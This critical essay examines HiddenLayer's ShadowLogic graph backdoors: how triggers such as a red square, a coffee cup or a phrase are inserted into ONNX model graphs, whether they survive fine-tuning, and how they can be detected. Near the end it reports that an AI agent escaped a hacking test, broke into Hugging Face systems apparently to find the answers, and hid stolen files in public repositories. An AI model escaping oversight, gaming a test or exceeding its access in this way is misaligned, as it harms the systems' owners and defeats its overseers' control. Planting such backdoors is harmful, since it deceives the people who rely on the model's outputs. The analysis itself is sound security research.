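Most earlier model backdoors were added during training. In *BadNets* (2017), researchers at New York University added a small mark to some training pictures and gave them the wrong label. The model learned to connect the mark with that label and stored the connection in its weights. This method requires the attacker to control some of the training, and later training by somebody else may weaken the backdoor.

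ShadowLogic changes a model's computational graph, the stored map of the operations the model performs and their order. If the weights are the quantities in a recipe, the graph is the list of steps. The attacker takes a finished model and adds a branch that checks for the trigger. When the trigger is present, the branch replaces the model's answer with the attacker's. Otherwise, the answer is unchanged. The attacker needs no training data or retraining.

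HiddenLayer calls such backdoors "codeless", which is true in that no separate program runs on the victim's computer. But a graph is a set of instructions, and Wickens and colleagues compared it to the code in a compiled program. The branch is in effect a small program built from the same kinds of calculation as the rest of the model. It can falsify the model's answers but can't encrypt the victim's files, so the harm depends on how people use the answers.

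The team worked in ONNX, the format in which it had earlier found no way to run code. The post lists TensorFlow, CoreML and OpenVINO as other formats that store a graph and are vulnerable to the same attack. A Safetensors file holds only weights, so it has no graph to alter, but the software that loads it must still get the model's design from another source.

### The demonstrations

The team started with ResNet, the family of image classifiers they had used for the ransomware demonstration. They took 11 pictures, including three dogs, a hammer and a parachute, and made a copy of each with a red square in the corner. The altered model gave the originals their usual labels but labelled every copy a tench, a freshwater fish. The unaltered model still recognised the copies, so the square alone didn't cause the mislabelling.

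Eleven pictures are enough to show that the branch works, since it follows a fixed rule, but they give little indication of how often it would be triggered by accident. The rule checked for pure red anywhere in the picture, so the model would presumably also label an ordinary photograph with a pure red spot as a tench.

In a variation, the trigger was the model's own output, so whenever it recognised a German shepherd, it reported a Pomeranian. Wickens and colleagues considered this far less conspicuous, and it doesn't require anyone to mark the picture. But anyone who tested the model on a few German shepherds would notice.

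The next target was YOLO, an object detector common in smart cameras. The altered version stopped reporting a person when a cup was also in view, so an intruder could avoid detection by carrying a mug. Wickens and colleagues wrote that it ran with no loss of performance, but gave no measurements.

They also altered Phi-3 Mini, a small language model from Microsoft. After a trigger phrase, it produced a preset sentence saying that it had been jailbroken and would follow all instructions. The branch only forced those words, so the demonstration did not show that the model's safety training had stopped working.

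The team concluded from these examples that no kind of AI model was immune. That is a reasonable inference for models stored as graphs, because the method doesn't depend on what the model is for. But the attacker still has to get an altered file to the victim. Many people use AI models that run on the developer's servers, and an attacker would have to break into those servers to replace the file.

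### How HiddenLayer presented it

In a press release the same day, Bonner, then VP of Research, called graph backdoors "a critical concern in the modern AI threat landscape" and described a method that "bypasses traditional security controls" (HiddenLayer, 2024). The claim about bypassing controls is fair if the controls are scanners that look for dangerous code. The claim that the backdoors are a critical concern is harder to support, because neither the release nor the post identified a real attack of this kind.

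The release also warned that an attacker could alter any fact in a generative model and so spread disinformation. That goes well beyond making a small model print one sentence. HiddenLayer had a commercial interest, and the release ends with a description of its platform.

SecurityWeek's *ShadowLogic Attack Targets AI Model Graphs to Create Codeless Backdoors* repeated the claims without testing them or quoting an outside researcher. In the ResNet example, a trigger check inside the altered model output the equivalent of true or false, and the user saw "tench". The article wrongly reported the true-or-false output as the model's answer.

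### Earlier work on the same idea

The general idea was at least two years old when HiddenLayer called the technique novel. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, June 2022) described backdoors built into a model's design instead of its weights. The trigger was a tiny checkerboard in the corner of a picture. On a standard test with ten categories, one of the altered models was right on 80.2 percent of normal pictures and 10 percent of pictures with the checkerboard, which is no better than guessing.

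They in turn cited a 2021 study by Li and colleagues, who had added a backdoor to a model already compiled for use, an approach even closer to ShadowLogic. The October post discusses BadNets and a 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, but it does not discuss the Li study or the one that cited it.

ShadowLogic went further than the 2022 checkerboard, which only made the model get things wrong, by forcing the model to give an answer the attacker chose. The team also showed how easily the idea carried over to several kinds of model in a format that companies commonly use. ShadowLogic is a useful demonstration of a known weakness, but not the "groundbreaking discovery" described in the press release.

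### Does the backdoor survive further training?

People who download a model often fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data for a particular job. Wickens and colleagues wrote that their backdoor "will persist across fine-tuning", and the press release repeated the claim, but the post includes no experiment testing it.

A later survey from the Alan Turing Institute overstated the evidence for the claim. In *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), Childress, Collyer and Knapp wrote that ShadowLogic had survived complete retraining on ImageNet, a large collection of pictures, but the October post contains no such test. They credit a very similar test to Langford and colleagues, so they may have confused the two.

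The claim was still plausible, since fine-tuning normally changes the weights and leaves the graph alone. Bober-Irizar and colleagues had also tested their own backdoor, built into the model's design, by training models on German traffic signs and fine-tuning them on Belgian ones. A BadNets backdoor faded slowly, and one made by editing the weights directly disappeared after a single pass through the new data. The backdoor in the design survived fine-tuning, and it also survived when they discarded all the weights and retrained the model from scratch on a different task.

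HiddenLayer published its own test in August 2025. In *Persistent Backdoors*, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) trained a small model to detect whether a picture contained a person, as a security camera might. They gave one copy a ShadowLogic branch that reported no person whenever a red square appeared in the corner. They gave another copy a conventional backdoor by fine-tuning it on altered data in which 30 percent of the pictures of people had the wrong label. Then they fine-tuned both copies on clean pictures.

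| Model | Accuracy on normal pictures | Success of the red square |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no backdoor | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| ShadowLogic | 76.77% | 100% |
| ShadowLogic after clean fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
| Conventional backdoor | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| Conventional backdoor after clean fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

Ring and Divyanshu wrote that the conventional backdoor had lost more than half of its effect, but their figures suggest that it had disappeared completely. At that point, the backdoored model scored 35.68 percent, no higher than the 36.16 percent that the original model scored without a backdoor, presumably through ordinary mistakes.

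The test supports the 2024 claim, though any other result would have been surprising, because the branch followed a fixed rule that gave training nothing to adjust and overrode whatever the rest of the model calculated. The conventional backdoor was also a weak comparison, since it lowered the model's accuracy by more than nine percentage points. In the 2022 study, the BadNets model was almost as accurate as the clean one (81.2 percent against 81.4), and its trigger worked almost perfectly. Ring and Divyanshu tested only one small model, with a short training run.

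In practice, the attack also depends on the victim using the attacker's version of the model's design. Ring and Divyanshu used ChatGPT to write the branch into the model's PyTorch definition, and found that it still worked after they converted the model to ONNX and then to an NVIDIA format. Someone who fine-tunes that model keeps the attacker's design, but copying only the weights into a clean version of the design should not carry over the branch.

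Whether a ShadowLogic backdoor survives fine-tuning in language models is still an open question. In October 2025, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) reported in *ShadowLogic*, a conference paper with the same name as the post, that a graph backdoor could switch off many of the safety refusals of two small language models. They had not tested whether it survived fine-tuning, but called this plausible and said it needed further study. Three months later, Divyanshu (2026) wrote in *Agentic ShadowLogic* as though the team had already demonstrated persistence on ResNet, YOLO and Phi-3, but the team's published figures were for the small person detector.

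### Can anyone find it?

The October post closes with a warning about "undetectable backdoors", but its own illustrations show the altered models in an ordinary graph viewer, where the extra branch is clearly visible. Anyone who knows what the graph should look like can see a ShadowLogic branch, whereas OceanLotus had scattered its payload through the pixels of a picture.

A trusted copy of the original is therefore the best defence. Schulz and colleagues recommended that companies compute a digital fingerprint of the whole graph, check that fingerprint against a public register of verified models, and compare graphs automatically each time they deploy a model. A fingerprint of the weights alone would miss the change. The researchers expected comparison to work because their method leaves visible traces in the graph's structure, even though they had disguised the trigger check in their own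 version.

These checks can't help if the publisher is the attacker, because the registered original would already contain the branch. They could also produce false alarms. Converting or optimising a model can legitimately alter its graph, so someone has to look into each mismatch.

Without a trusted copy, the search is much harder. Childress and colleagues judged that automatic inspection of a graph was quick and caught obvious additions, such as an unexpected path from input to output, but often missed logic that an attacker had disguised or spread over many parts of the model. Testing the model's behaviour helps only if the tester happens to use the trigger, which may be very obscure. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, triggered some of their backdoors with a Cyrillic letter that looks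 exactly like a Latin "o". A simple branch can be easy to remove once found, though. In one case from the survey, removing it reduced the attack's success rate from 100 percent to 2 percent without hurting normal accuracy.

These backdoors are hard to spot by eye. The survey cites a study by Langford and colleagues in which only 37 percent of professional reviewers noticed one. Reading the source files that define a model would not reveal a backdoor that the attacker had added only to the exported version.

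The usual scanners, which check for functions on a list of dangerous ones, offer little help. According to *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026), they do not analyse what a graph does as a whole, so a branch made of ordinary calculations contains nothing on their lists.

HiddenLayer says its own scanner does better. Less than a year after the company warned of backdoors that nobody could detect, Ring and Divyanshu showed the scanner flagging their altered model. Divyanshu reported the same for the 2026 version. In both cases, the scanner caught an example that the company's own researchers had built. Neither post gives a false alarm rate or a detection rate for backdoors built by others.

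False alarms matter because it is unclear whether anyone has used such a backdoor in a real attack. The security firm Protect AI has flagged suspicious graphs on Hugging Face, including one in a file called SoccerTwos. In July 2025, Childress and colleagues noted that no public analysis had shown the dormant branches could be triggered, and treated them as suspicious. Elsewhere in the same survey, they call Protect AI's findings confirmed, which seems to contradict this. It would have been fair in 2024 to call ShadowLogic hard to detect without a clean copy, but "undetectable" was too strong.

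### Who wrote the later work

The October 2024 post lists Bonner third of three authors and doesn't include a breakdown of who did what. He did not co-write the main follow-ups. Ring and Divyanshu wrote the persistence test. Schulz and colleagues presented their paper at the 2025 Conference on Applied Machine Learning for Information Security and cited the original post as earlier work. Divyanshu alone wrote *Agentic ShadowLogic*, dated January 22, 2026, which extends the idea to AI systems that use outside tools and urges companies to inspect the graphs of public models before using them.

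HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) is much closer to Bonner's old work at Cylance. In July 2026, an AI agent running on OpenAI models escaped from a test of its hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, apparently to find the answers. It stored tools and stolen files in public repositories, and HiddenLayer's monitoring found two of those repositories. The report, published on July 31, analyzes the 510 files the company retrieved, which cover about eight and a half hours of the five-day intrusion.

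The researchers found an agent that was technically very capable but seemed to remember little. It had built the same sequence for getting into the system at least three times and had guessed at filenames it could have found by listing the directory. Its tools went far beyond what it needed to find the answers to a test. The researchers said they could not determine its motives from the files.

They also warned against judging an attacker by a sample of its tools, because the same operation had produced careful encryption and a crude eight-line password stealer on the same day. In 2018, the Cylance team had judged OceanLotus in roughly that way, inferring that the group was well funded from how its programs shared code. That inference may have been right for a human group, but it would be riskier now.

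This analysis and the May 2026 post on the fake OpenAI release are both credited to the "HiddenLayer Research Team". The page for the longer companion report, HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, lists no author. Given his background, Bonner may have worked on any of the three, but none lists him as an author.

Much of the team's other recent work is about AI agents, especially coding agents. HiddenLayer's 2026 research listings include *Man-in-the-Model*, on hijacking coding agents, and a security framework for such agents. By late November, its *Innovation Hub* also listed a flaw in ChatGPT Sites and several in Mistral Vibe, a coding assistant. These listings don't include authors, and none of the individual bylines known from 2026 is Bonner's.
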